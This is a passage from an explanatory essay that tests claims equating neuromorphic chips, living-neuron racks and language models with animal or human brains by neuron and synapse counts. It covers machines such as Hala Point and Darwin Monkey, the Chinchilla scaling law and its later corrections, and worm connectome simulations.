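TrueNorth (IBM): 4,096 × 256 ≈ 1.05 million

Hala Point (Intel): 140,544 × 8,192 ≈ 1.15 billion

Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University): 960 chips × 575 × 4,096 ≈ 2.26 billion

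None of these calculations involves a trained network. The machine can't compute anything until someone loads connections and weights, and even a network that used the machine's full capacity could have random weights and do nothing useful.

The maximum numbers of neurons and synapses may also be hard to reach at the same time. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) lists Intel's first Loihi chip as supporting about 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses. The chip has 128 cores with 2 megabits of memory each, or about 268 million bits in all. That is about two bits per synapse, and the same memory must also hold the neurons' voltages and settings. Loihi's most precise weights take nine bits each, so at that precision the chip could store fewer than 30 million separate weights, or about 230 per neuron.

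| Machine | Year | Room for neurons | Room for synapses | Synapses per neuron | Comparison made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, 48 chips | 2015 | 48 million | 13 billion | 256 | Rodent |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | up to 1 billion | depends on the program | depends on the program | 1 per cent of a human brain |
| Pohoiki Springs | 2020 | 100 million | 100 billion | 1,000 | Small mammal |
| Hala Point | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | Owl, or the cortex of a capuchin monkey |
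| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | Macaque |

Intel's Hala Point can hold more than eleven times as many neurons as the earlier Pohoiki Springs, but less than a third more synapses. Darwin Monkey can hold almost twice as many neurons as Hala Point and somewhat fewer synapses. Comparisons between these machines and animal brains moved from small mammals to monkeys mostly because each artificial neuron had fewer connections.

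### TrueNorth and SpiNNaker

In 2014 IBM announced TrueNorth, the chip that Modha's team had simulated on a supercomputer two years earlier. One chip has about as many neurons as a honeybee and uses roughly 65 milliwatts. Each core has a grid of 256 input lines crossing 256 neurons, with a single bit at each crossing to show whether a synapse is there. A neuron can therefore have at most 256 synapses. TrueNorth cannot learn, so users train a network on another computer and copy the result onto the chip.

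In IBM's main demonstration, TrueNorth found and labelled people, cyclists and vehicles in street video at 30 frames a second. Ma and colleagues list later results on two standard tests, in which it correctly identified 99.4 per cent of handwritten digits and 83.4 per cent of small photographs in ten categories. These abilities are useful in a chip that uses so little power, but they overlap very little with a honeybee's. A bee controls its own flight, finds its way home and can learn the matching rule in Giurfa's maze.

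In 2015 IBM connected 48 of the chips into a system with about two-thirds as many neurons as a mouse, and a *Wired* headline called it a "rodent brain". Researchers used it to run networks that recognised images and speech, but nobody tested it on anything a rodent does.

SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, uses about a million small processors of a type common in mobile phones. Software simulates the neurons, so the machine has no fixed neuron count. Its builders aimed to simulate up to a billion neurons in real time, which they described as 1 per cent of a human brain. Ma and colleagues left SpiNNaker out of their ranking by neuron count because its scale depends on the memory attached to its chips.

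In 2019 Oliver Rhodes and colleagues at Manchester used SpiNNaker to run a model of the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex in real time. The model had about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, or nearly 4,000 synapses per neuron. Running it tested the simulator better than a neuron count would, because researchers could compare the results with those from the same model on a conventional computer. But the model was less than a ten-thousandth of the size SpiNNaker's builders had aimed for. SpiNNaker has also recognised handwritten digits with 95 per cent accuracy, using a network of fewer than 2,000 units.

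### Hala Point and the owl

Intel's Pohoiki Springs contained 768 Loihi chips. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) describes using the system to find the stored items most similar to a new one. Search engines and recommendation systems need to do this quickly, but this task does not test whether a machine can do what a small mammal can.

Hala Point followed in April 2024, with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel compared the machine's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain and a capuchin monkey's cortex, but said it "is not intended for neuroscience modeling". Intel also reported more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional neural networks, and said this matched or exceeded the efficiency of ordinary processors and graphics chips.

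The small print of the announcement describes the test behind that figure. The network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 30 million neurons, less than 3 per cent of the number Hala Point can hold. Intel removed 90 per cent of the connections, which left about 6 billion, and fed the network random noise. Noise is a reasonable input for measuring speed and energy use, but there is no right answer for the network to give, so the test could not show any ability.

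Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Craig Vineyard, who leads the work there, said in Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* that the team was still developing algorithms to use a system of that size efficiently. The planned uses included physics calculations, designing electronic devices and more detailed climate models. An owl can do none of these, so the comparison with an owl fits Hala Point's purpose no better than it fits its tests.

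### The arithmetic of Darwin Monkey

Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, in August 2025. It contains 960 Darwin3 chips and typically uses about 2,000 watts. Its predecessor, Darwin Mouse, had 120 million neurons. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* called Darwin Monkey "roughly on par with the neural structure of a macaque".

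Darwin Monkey has room for somewhat more neurons than the 1.7 billion in a rhesus macaque's cortex, but at most about two-thirds as many as in the macaque's whole brain.

Darwin Monkey has far fewer synapses than a macaque's cortex. It has 100 billion synapses for 2 billion neurons, or 50 per neuron, while a typical neuron in a primate's cortex has thousands. If each of the macaque's 1.7 billion cortical neurons had only 2,000 synapses, its cortex would have 3.4 trillion, 34 times as many as Darwin Monkey.

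Darwin Monkey could hold far fewer neurons if each had a realistic number of connections. *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* (2021) describes a plan to simulate part of a mouse's visual cortex with about 250,000 neurons and 500 million synapses, or 2,000 synapses per neuron. At that density, Darwin Monkey's 100 billion synapses would be enough for 50 million neurons, fewer than a mouse has. At the 7,000 synapses per neuron often assumed for human cortex, they would be enough for about 14 million.

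Darwin Monkey's synapse count is close to the 89 billion estimated for a mouse's neocortex and less than a quarter of the number in IBM's "rat-scale" simulation of 2007. Its builders named it after the monkey, whose neuron count is comparable to the machine's.

### What Darwin Monkey and its chips have done

eHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) lists logical reasoning, writing and mathematical problem-solving among the machine's demonstrations. No monkey can write an essay or solve a written mathematics problem. Darwin Monkey did these things by running a language model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and the model's ability came from its training on text. The demonstrations show that the hardware can run such a model. They are no evidence that two billion simulated neurons produce reasoning, since DeepSeek's models do the same tasks on ordinary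 graphics chips.

DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, R1, has 671 billion parameters, several times the number of synapses on Darwin Monkey. The team probably used a much smaller version, adapted to work with spikes.

The team also used the machine for what eHangzhou calls preliminary simulations of the brains of roundworms, zebrafish, mice and macaques. *DarwinWafer* (2025) describes a related system of 64 Darwin3 chips joined on one disc of silicon, with two simulated zebrafish brains on a single chip and a mouse brain spread over 32. The paper measures the simulations' fidelity by correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, and reports 0.896 for the zebrafish and 0.645 for the mouse.

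Those 32 chips can hold about 75 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has. But their share of the system's synapses is 3.2 billion, less than 4 per cent of the estimate for the mouse's neocortex alone. The simulated mouse therefore lacked most of a mouse's connections, and neither correlation measures behaviour.

Ma and colleagues tested the Darwin3 chip on more ordinary tasks. In one test, they combined five versions of a trained image-recognition network, which voted on each picture. This increased the number of neurons fivefold, to about 1.05 million, but raised accuracy only from 92.98 to 93.48 per cent.

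The other test was to find a path through a maze. The team assigned one neuron to each square, so that spikes spread along the open paths and strengthened the synapses there. A maze of 1,534 by 1,534 squares needs 2.35 million neurons, almost exactly the number on the chip. More neurons bring more ability in this test, because a chip with half as many could not hold the maze. But each neuron follows the same rule in small and large mazes, and the extra neurons only represent more squares.

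Darwin3 solved the largest maze in 22 seconds on 1.8 watts. A conventional processor rated at 205 watts was faster on small mazes, slower on mazes of 500 by 500 or larger, and failed on the two largest. Ma and colleagues attribute the processor's difficulty to a search method that relies heavily on recursion, in which a procedure repeatedly calls itself. Standard search methods can avoid recursion and should handle 2.35 million squares easily, so the comparison probably exaggerates the chip's speed advantage, though its power advantage is more convincing.

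No neuromorphic computer announced in 2026 seems to have exceeded Darwin Monkey's neuron count. Some developers advertise other qualities, such as speed. In July, researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a chip that reconstructs the folded surface of a brain in less than half a second. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'*, reported the chip's speed but not its neuron count. Speed is more useful than a neuron count to a surgeon who wants to use the chip during an operation.

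### Why the builders want more neurons

Most builders of these machines have aims that do not depend on matching an animal's brain. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Rhodes said that researchers use the machines for AI tasks and to model parts of the brain. Energy use matters for both purposes. SpiNNaker's processors sleep when no spikes arrive, and keeping memory close to them reduces the energy needed to move data. Rhodes acknowledged that this design limits the algorithms the machines can run.

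Darwin Monkey uses about 1/700 of the power of the computer on which IBM ran its cat-scale simulation. It has room for more neurons than that simulation, but only about 1/90 as many synapses. It still uses about a millionth of a watt per neuron, some 4,000 times as much as a human brain, and its neurons have far fewer connections. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work beside graphics chips rather than replace them, and to take on jobs such as processing signals from cameras and sensors where power is scarce.

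Brad Aimone, a neuroscientist at Sandia, makes a stronger case for size, arguing that a neuromorphic computer spreads its work over many neurons at once, so more neurons allow a more complex calculation. He cites mammal brains and AI models as evidence that "Bigger is far better". He also thinks small machines have forced researchers to work on small problems, and that neuromorphic computing's advantages will show best at the scale of real brains.

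Aimone is right that a larger machine can run networks that a smaller one cannot, and researchers need large machines to find out which of those networks are useful. But his examples do not show that extra neurons alone will bring ability. Mammals with large brains also inherit a brain organisation shaped by evolution, and developers train large AI models on enormous amounts of data. The two Darwin3 tests suggest that the benefit of more neurons depends on the task and on how the network uses them. A simulation at the scale of a real brain also needs a realistic number of synapses, which the headline figures for Hala Point and Darwin Monkey do not provide.

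### Living neurons in a dish

Markram objected that the neurons in IBM's cat-scale simulation were too simple. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, avoids this problem by using living neurons. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company described DishBrain, a system in which about 800,000 human or mouse brain cells grew on a plate of electrodes and controlled the paddle in a simplified version of the video game *Pong*.

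The electrodes stimulated the cells at places and rates that depended on the position of the ball. A computer measured the activity in other parts of the dish and used it to move the paddle up or down. The cells received a short, regular pulse when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. Kagan's team expected the cells to change their activity to make their input more predictable, which they could do by hitting the ball.

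In 20-minute sessions, the rallies became longer after the first five minutes. Cultures that received no feedback did not improve in the same way, which suggests the feedback caused the change. The improvement was modest, and the rallies remained short.

Kagan's team called the behaviour sentience, which they defined narrowly as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The following year, Fuat Balcı and about thirty other researchers objected in the same journal that the results did not justify describing the cells as sentient or intelligent. Most readers take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test. The more limited finding, that feedback can change how a culture responds, does not depend on calling the behaviour sentience.

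DishBrain also tests the size argument directly, because it uses living brain cells. Its 800,000 cells roughly match the number of neurons in a honeybee, but the dish got only slightly better at returning a ball. Unlike a bee's neurons, its cells had not developed together in an animal with eyes, muscles and inherited wiring.

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a computer that keeps neurons grown from human stem cells alive on a chip for up to six months. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026), Cortical Labs later trained an array of these units to play *Doom*, a shooting game. Conventional software translates the game into electrical signals and the neurons' responses into moves. To find out how much the neurons contribute, researchers would need to replace the neurons' responses with random signals and compare the scores.

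On 6 August 2026 the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs showed guests a rack of 20 CL1 units. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives about 800,000 neurons for each unit and 16 million for the rack, which it compares with a frog's brain. Nexithon Technologies gives about 200,000 for each unit, which would put the rack at 4 million.

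The partners promote the rack mainly as a way to save electricity. Stan (2026) points out in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that their announcement contained no energy figures. Cortical Labs says each unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts, including the equipment that keeps the cells alive. Even with 16 million neurons, the rack uses at least 50 millionths of a watt per neuron, about 50 times as much as Darwin Monkey. Power per neuron is a poor measure of useful work, but the company has published no test that compares the rack with conventional computers on the same task.

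The rack has therefore shown that living neurons can operate in something like a data centre, but not yet that they can do a job there. The cells die after about six months and anything they have learned is lost, whereas the weights of an artificial network can be copied indefinitely. The frog comparison is also based on the combined total for 20 separate cultures, which have no synapses between them. Counted the same way, Cortical Labs' 120 units in Melbourne would have 96 million neurons, more than a mouse.

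## Language model parameters compared with synapses, 2020 to 2026

Darwin Monkey generated its essays by running a language model, an artificial neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Since 2020, people have also compared language models with brains. Developers who publish a model's size usually give its number of parameters, so people compare that number with an animal's synapse count rather than its neuron count.

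### GPT-3, the bee and the rumour about GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, so GPT-3 has about 175 times as many parameters as a bee has synapses. It has about twice as many parameters as a mouse's neocortex has synapses, and about a sixth as many as the whole mouse brain has, if the doubtful figure of a trillion is right. None of these comparisons helps predict what GPT-3 can do. It can write a plausible news article, which bees and mice cannot do, but it cannot forage as they do because it has no body.

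The human brain is popularly said to have 100 trillion synapses, about 570 times the number of parameters in GPT-3. Anyone who accepted the size argument could therefore expect a model that much larger than GPT-3 to have human ability. In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras Systems announced that a cluster of its machines could run a network with 120 trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared this with the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and VentureBeat (2021) quoted the company's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, on "enabling brain-scale neural networks".

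Cerebras was describing the size of network its system could hold, as Intel did with Hala Point. Feldman told Will Knight of *Wired*, in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, that the company had tested the system with "synthetic parameters" but had not trained a model, because no model of that size existed yet. He also said that, based on talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have about 100 trillion parameters and not to be ready for several years.

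In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a blogger admits that he helped spread the 100 trillion figure. A month after the *Wired* article, he published a post headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters", which about 100,000 people read. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meeting, and the blogger published a correction in April 2022. The rumour spread much further after ChatGPT came out, when two charts comparing GPT-3 with the imagined GPT-4 got 5 million views on Twitter. Altman called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview that Futurism reported. The figure is also the commonly quoted number of synapses in the human brain, which probably made it more memorable.

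OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and, for the first time, kept the number of parameters secret. The Decoder relayed a report by the news site Semafor that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, about six times as many as GPT-3. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3. If the reported figure is right, the rumoured 100 trillion was 100 times too high, and this large gain in ability did not require nearly as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

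### Hinton's remark

After leaving Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the usual method of training neural networks, told an interviewer that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections and that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, according to Fortune (2023). Later that year, in CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, he compared a trillion connections in the largest chatbots with 100 trillion in the brain and concluded that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

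The same ratio can support the opposite conclusion, because if human ability requires 100 trillion connections, a model with a trillion has 1 per cent of what it needs. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, gives a wider gap, estimating that the brain has 600 trillion synapses, about 300 times as many connections as GPT-4. This estimate is too high because it applies the cortex's average of 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain. Stone doubts that size alone explains competence, and points out that bees perform complex tasks with very small brains.

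Hinton's observation counts strongly against the claim that a system needs as many connections as the brain to store as many facts as a person knows. It is weaker evidence that the models have a better learning method than the brain, because they are trained on far more language than a person encounters. A person who heard three words every second, day and night, for 32 years would hear about 3 billion words, or one for every 33,000 synapses. Developers often train a model on 20 tokens or more for every parameter. That is over half a million times as much text per connection, so it would be surprising if each connection in the model did not hold more facts.

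People also learn from what they see and touch, which adds an enormous amount of raw data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) argues that this doesn't close the gap, because most sensory input is repetitive and predictable, and deaf or blind people often have normal reasoning ability. If so, brains learn much more from each piece of data, while language models store more in each connection.

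A brain also uses its synapses to see, keep its balance and control its muscles, and nobody knows what share of them stores the kind of knowledge Hinton had in mind. If the share were 1 per cent, about a trillion of a person's synapses would store that knowledge, and the difference in connections would disappear.

### What a parameter is worth

These arguments all assume that one parameter is equivalent to one synapse. How good that assumption is depends on what is being compared, such as stored information or computation.

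Comparing parameters with synapses is harder when a network uses the same weight for many connections. An image-recognition network that applies the same nine weights at each of 10,000 places in a picture has nine parameters but 90,000 connections, so counting parameters makes it look much smaller than a brain that does the same job. Language models reuse their weights mainly across the tokens of a text, much as a brain uses the same synapses for one word after another, so this sharing affects the comparison less.

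Many language models also use only some of their parameters for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, and a small part of the network selects a few blocks for each token. Google's Switch Transformer of 2021 had 1.7 trillion parameters, more than Semafor's figure for GPT-4, but needed much less computation than an ordinary model of that size. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The total is the better number to compare with synapses when considering stored knowledge, while the number used per token is better when considering computation. The brain's equivalent of the number used per token would be the number of synapses active at a given moment, which is also a small share of the total.

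One parameter holds about as much information as one synapse, so adjusting for precision makes little difference to the comparison. From measurements of synapse size, researchers have estimated that the strength of one synapse carries about five bits of information, enough to distinguish 32 levels. Developers typically train models with 16 or 32 bits for each parameter, but they can usually round the trained parameters to eight bits, or even four, without much loss of ability.

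But a synapse also carries information through which neurons it connects. Suppose a neuron can reach 10,000 others and connects to 1,000 of them. Recording which 1,000 takes about 4,700 bits, or 4.7 bits per synapse, nearly as much as the strengths carry. This is an upper limit, since many of those connections may form by chance. Unlike ordinary parameters, synapses also become stronger or weaker for a fraction of a second after use. Both points suggest that one synapse is worth somewhat more than one parameter, but far less than a thousand.

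### A network that imitates one neuron

Studies of whole neurons give much higher estimates of how many artificial components match a biological one. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single cell. They used equations for a neuron's behaviour to calculate its response to thousands of random inputs, then trained deep networks on the results, according to Nautilus. For one type of cell from a rat's cortex, they needed five to eight layers of artificial units, mainly because of NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that respond disproportionately when several nearby inputs arrive together.

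In July 2026 the group published a comparison of human and rat neurons. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues had described it in an earlier version, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. They used detailed computer models of 12 human and 12 rat cells, with branches and realistic synapses. For each cell, they trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would spike. They counted the cells whose spikes the networks predicted least accurately as the most complex.

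Their score depends on a quantity called AUC. This is the chance that the network gives a higher rating to a random moment with a spike than to a random moment without one. The complexity index is

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. On the team's data page, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the simplest human cell scored 0.31 and the most complex rat cell scored 0.25, so the two groups do not overlap.

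Converted back, the averages correspond to an AUC of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. The network made about twice as many ranking errors on the human cells, but few on either. These figures understate the difficulty of predicting spikes, because the test cells fired only once a second on average. When only one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike, a network can rank nearly all moments correctly and still miss many spikes.

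Human cells have larger branches and stronger, steeper NMDA responses, and both seem to contribute to their greater complexity. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell a rat's synapses, the difference between the species shrank but did not vanish. Total branch area accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in complexity. The team also reports that 23 features of a cell's shape explain the variation completely, but this result means little because, with 24 cells, a formula with 23 adjustable weights and a constant can fit almost any set of scores exactly.

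A review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, reports that a representative human cell was harder to imitate than a rat cell at every network depth tested, so the result does not depend on using three layers. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, goes beyond the evidence in saying that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", and Dolan (2026) repeats the claim in *The secret to human cognition*. The study compared humans only with rats, and it did not measure behaviour, so it cannot show that complex neurons make people intelligent.

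The study weakens comparisons that treat all neurons as equal, including those between mammals. Using it to convert synapses into parameters is more questionable. The trained networks take up 59 megabytes each at four bytes per number, so each has nearly 15 million parameters. If the cell has 10,000 synapses, that is about 1,500 parameters per synapse, and a human brain would be equivalent to 10¹⁷ parameters or more.

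That figure is much too high an estimate of what the brain's work requires. Most of the 15 million parameters are probably there because the network needs a separate weight for each input at each of many past milliseconds, whereas a cell's membrane retains the effects of recent inputs automatically. The number of components needed for imitation also depends on which system is imitating the other. Reproducing one artificial unit that multiplies 16-bit numbers exactly would take many living neurons, but nobody concludes that the unit is equivalent to many neurons. A program that recognises a face may not need to reproduce the timing of every spike in the brain of a person recognising it.

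The conclusion therefore depends on how many parameters are counted as equal to one synapse. At 1,500 parameters per synapse, a trillion-parameter model is less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers a fraction this small implausible even for GPT-3, because the brain would then have to do 99,999 other things that each require as much capacity as all of GPT-3. At one parameter per synapse, GPT-3 is about 1/570 of a brain, which still seems to make the brain wasteful. The essay suggests that brains may be large because a network with many spare connections can learn from little data, but its author considers this idea unlikely.

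### The scaling law of 2022

Size predicts ability much better among similar models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that language models get better at predicting text at a regular rate as they grow. They advised developers with ten times as much computation to make a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and most of the large models of the next two years had between 137 and 530 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens of text.

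Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind, by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The results fitted a formula:

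L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

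Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between more parameters and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for the computation used to train it. They then used a similar amount to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

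| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total predicted loss, including E | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 60.0 per cent | 67.6 per cent |

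Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031, but its extra training text lowers it by 0.088. Reducing the loss from 1.99 to 1.94 raises the typical probability assigned to the right token from 13.7 to 14.4 per cent. This small improvement in prediction came with a gain of nearly eight points on the exam.

Chinchilla also outperformed GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared. It did worse than Gopher on only four of the exam's 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that four times as much training text is more likely to include some of the test material. They had also changed the training method slightly. Neither difference seems large enough to explain such consistent results.

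Parameter count alone would have ranked these models in the wrong order. The formula still predicts a benefit from size when everything else is equal. A model of Gopher's size trained on Chinchilla's text should have a loss about 0.03 lower than Chinchilla's, but training it would take four times as much computation. Parameter count supports the modest version of the size argument here because the models share a design and the formula accounts for their training.

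### Corrections to the formula

The published constants were wrong, though the main conclusion held. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula did not fit them well. The formula also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, as their other two methods recommended.

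One reason was that rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the training term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program averaged its errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. Stopping early also explains why the original paper reported implausibly little uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the programming mistake.

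The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They give a predicted loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage falls from 0.06 to less than 0.03. The best ratio becomes about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's design.

Even the parameter counts were uncertain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes reported in the original Chinchilla paper did not match the models' published dimensions. Sizes calculated with the standard formula differed from the reported ones by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. The team repeated the analysis with each set of sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter.

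Errors in counting parameters do more harm when they affect small and large models differently. Every model has a table that converts tokens into numbers. With the dimensions that Schaeffer and colleagues list, this table holds over a third of the parameters in the smallest model and about 1 per cent in the largest. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller but barely affects the count for large ones, which alters the apparent benefit of size. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this as part of the reason Kaplan's group and Hoffmann's reached different conclusions.

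The usual fitting program starts from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the range and spacing of those starting points "entirely heuristic". These arbitrary choices matter most for predictions far outside the original data, which included no models above about 16 billion parameters except for the test with Chinchilla.

### Small models with long training

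Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target for every model. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which grows with its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train small models on far more tokens per parameter to make them cheap to use.

For example, the corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is close to Gopher's 2.00, with one thirty-fifth of the parameters. Training would take about 40 per cent more computation than Gopher needed, but generating each token would take about a thirty-fifth as much. The formula is unreliable this far outside the data used to fit it, but the example shows that a parameter count reveals little when the amount of training is unknown.

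Improvements in data and training methods have further weakened the link between parameter count and ability. Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues both estimated algorithmic progress in terms of operations rather than parameters, so neither estimate directly measures ability per parameter. But the estimates imply that the formula's constants go out of date, so a curve fitted to models from 2022 should underestimate what a developer in 2026 can get from the same number of parameters and tokens.

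### From loss to ability

The formula predicts loss rather than what a model can do, which is what users care about. Within one series of models, a lower loss usually goes with better results, as it did with Gopher and Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists several complications. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although the loss falls smoothly, and larger models do worse on some tasks. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and learns to solve new ones only after much more training, with no change in its number of parameters.

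Later stages of training can also change a model's ability without changing its loss much. A formula for loss could not have predicted the rising scores of the three Claude Sonnet versions that Kaplan compared, or o3's lead over GPT-4.5.

Applying the formula to a brain shows that a comparison by size must also account for the amount of training. If the brain is treated as a model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on the 3 billion words of the earlier example, the corrected constants give a loss of about 2.54. Limited size contributes less than 0.01 and limited training contributes 0.71. A model with a billion parameters, one for each synapse in a honeybee, would reach about the same loss after training on 20 billion tokens.

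*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that even GPT-2, OpenAI's small model of 2019, seems to be better than people at guessing the next token. Yet people can do far more with language than GPT-2 could, including following an argument and answering questions about it. A lower loss, which means better next-token prediction, was a good sign of ability when Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, but ranking by loss would put GPT-2 above people.

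## Simulations built from measured worm and fly wiring, 2014 to 2026

The machines and models described so far matched animals only in the number of their parts. For two small animals, the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, researchers can also copy the wiring. These simulations take their connections from a connectome, a map of the animal's wiring, whereas Spaun's builders calculated its connections from the tasks they wanted it to do, and simulations on the scale of the human brain draw most of theirs at random. Comparing a connectome simulation with a control that has the same counts but shuffled connections shows what the wiring adds.

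### The worm's map and the worm's behaviour

In 2012 the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated the value of connectomes. Seung, who had criticised Blue Brain for guessing at its wiring, argued that a complete map could reveal how a brain computes. Movshon replied that even someone who knew every connection would not understand how the brain produces behaviour. Anatomists had had a map of the worm's 302 neurons since 1986, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*.

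Evidence from the worm supported Movshon's view. OpenWorm, an open-science project that published its approach in 2014, set out to simulate the whole animal, including its body. Twelve years later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, still described the whole-worm simulation as work in progress. Computing power was not the obstacle, since IBM's rat-scale simulation of 2007 had about 180,000 times as many neurons as a worm.

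The wiring map does not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, used a database that infers this from the genes each neuron expresses. The database clearly labels only 1,740 of the worm's connections, so the team chose at random whether each of the other 1,864 was excitatory or inhibitory. Most of the worm's neurons also respond in a graded way instead of firing spikes, and the map does not show how strongly each one responds.

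Neurons release neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids) and monoamines such as dopamine, which spread through the tissue and can affect cells that have no synapse with the sender. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) describes these signals as usually too weak to create widespread activity alone, though they can change how activity develops in the synaptic network. They are one likely reason that activity in living worms does not spread as the anatomy predicts.

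Worm models do better when researchers also fit them to recordings. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates about 15 neurons that control crawling, driven by more than 100 others. Researchers set the model's unknown values using recordings of activity across the brain, and it reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) describes a simulation that joins the wiring to a body and an environment. Its builders adjusted the connections to reproduce only some behaviours, and they warn that others may be inaccurate. Fitting also makes it harder to tell how much of a model's behaviour comes from the wiring.

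### A fly brain with one free parameter

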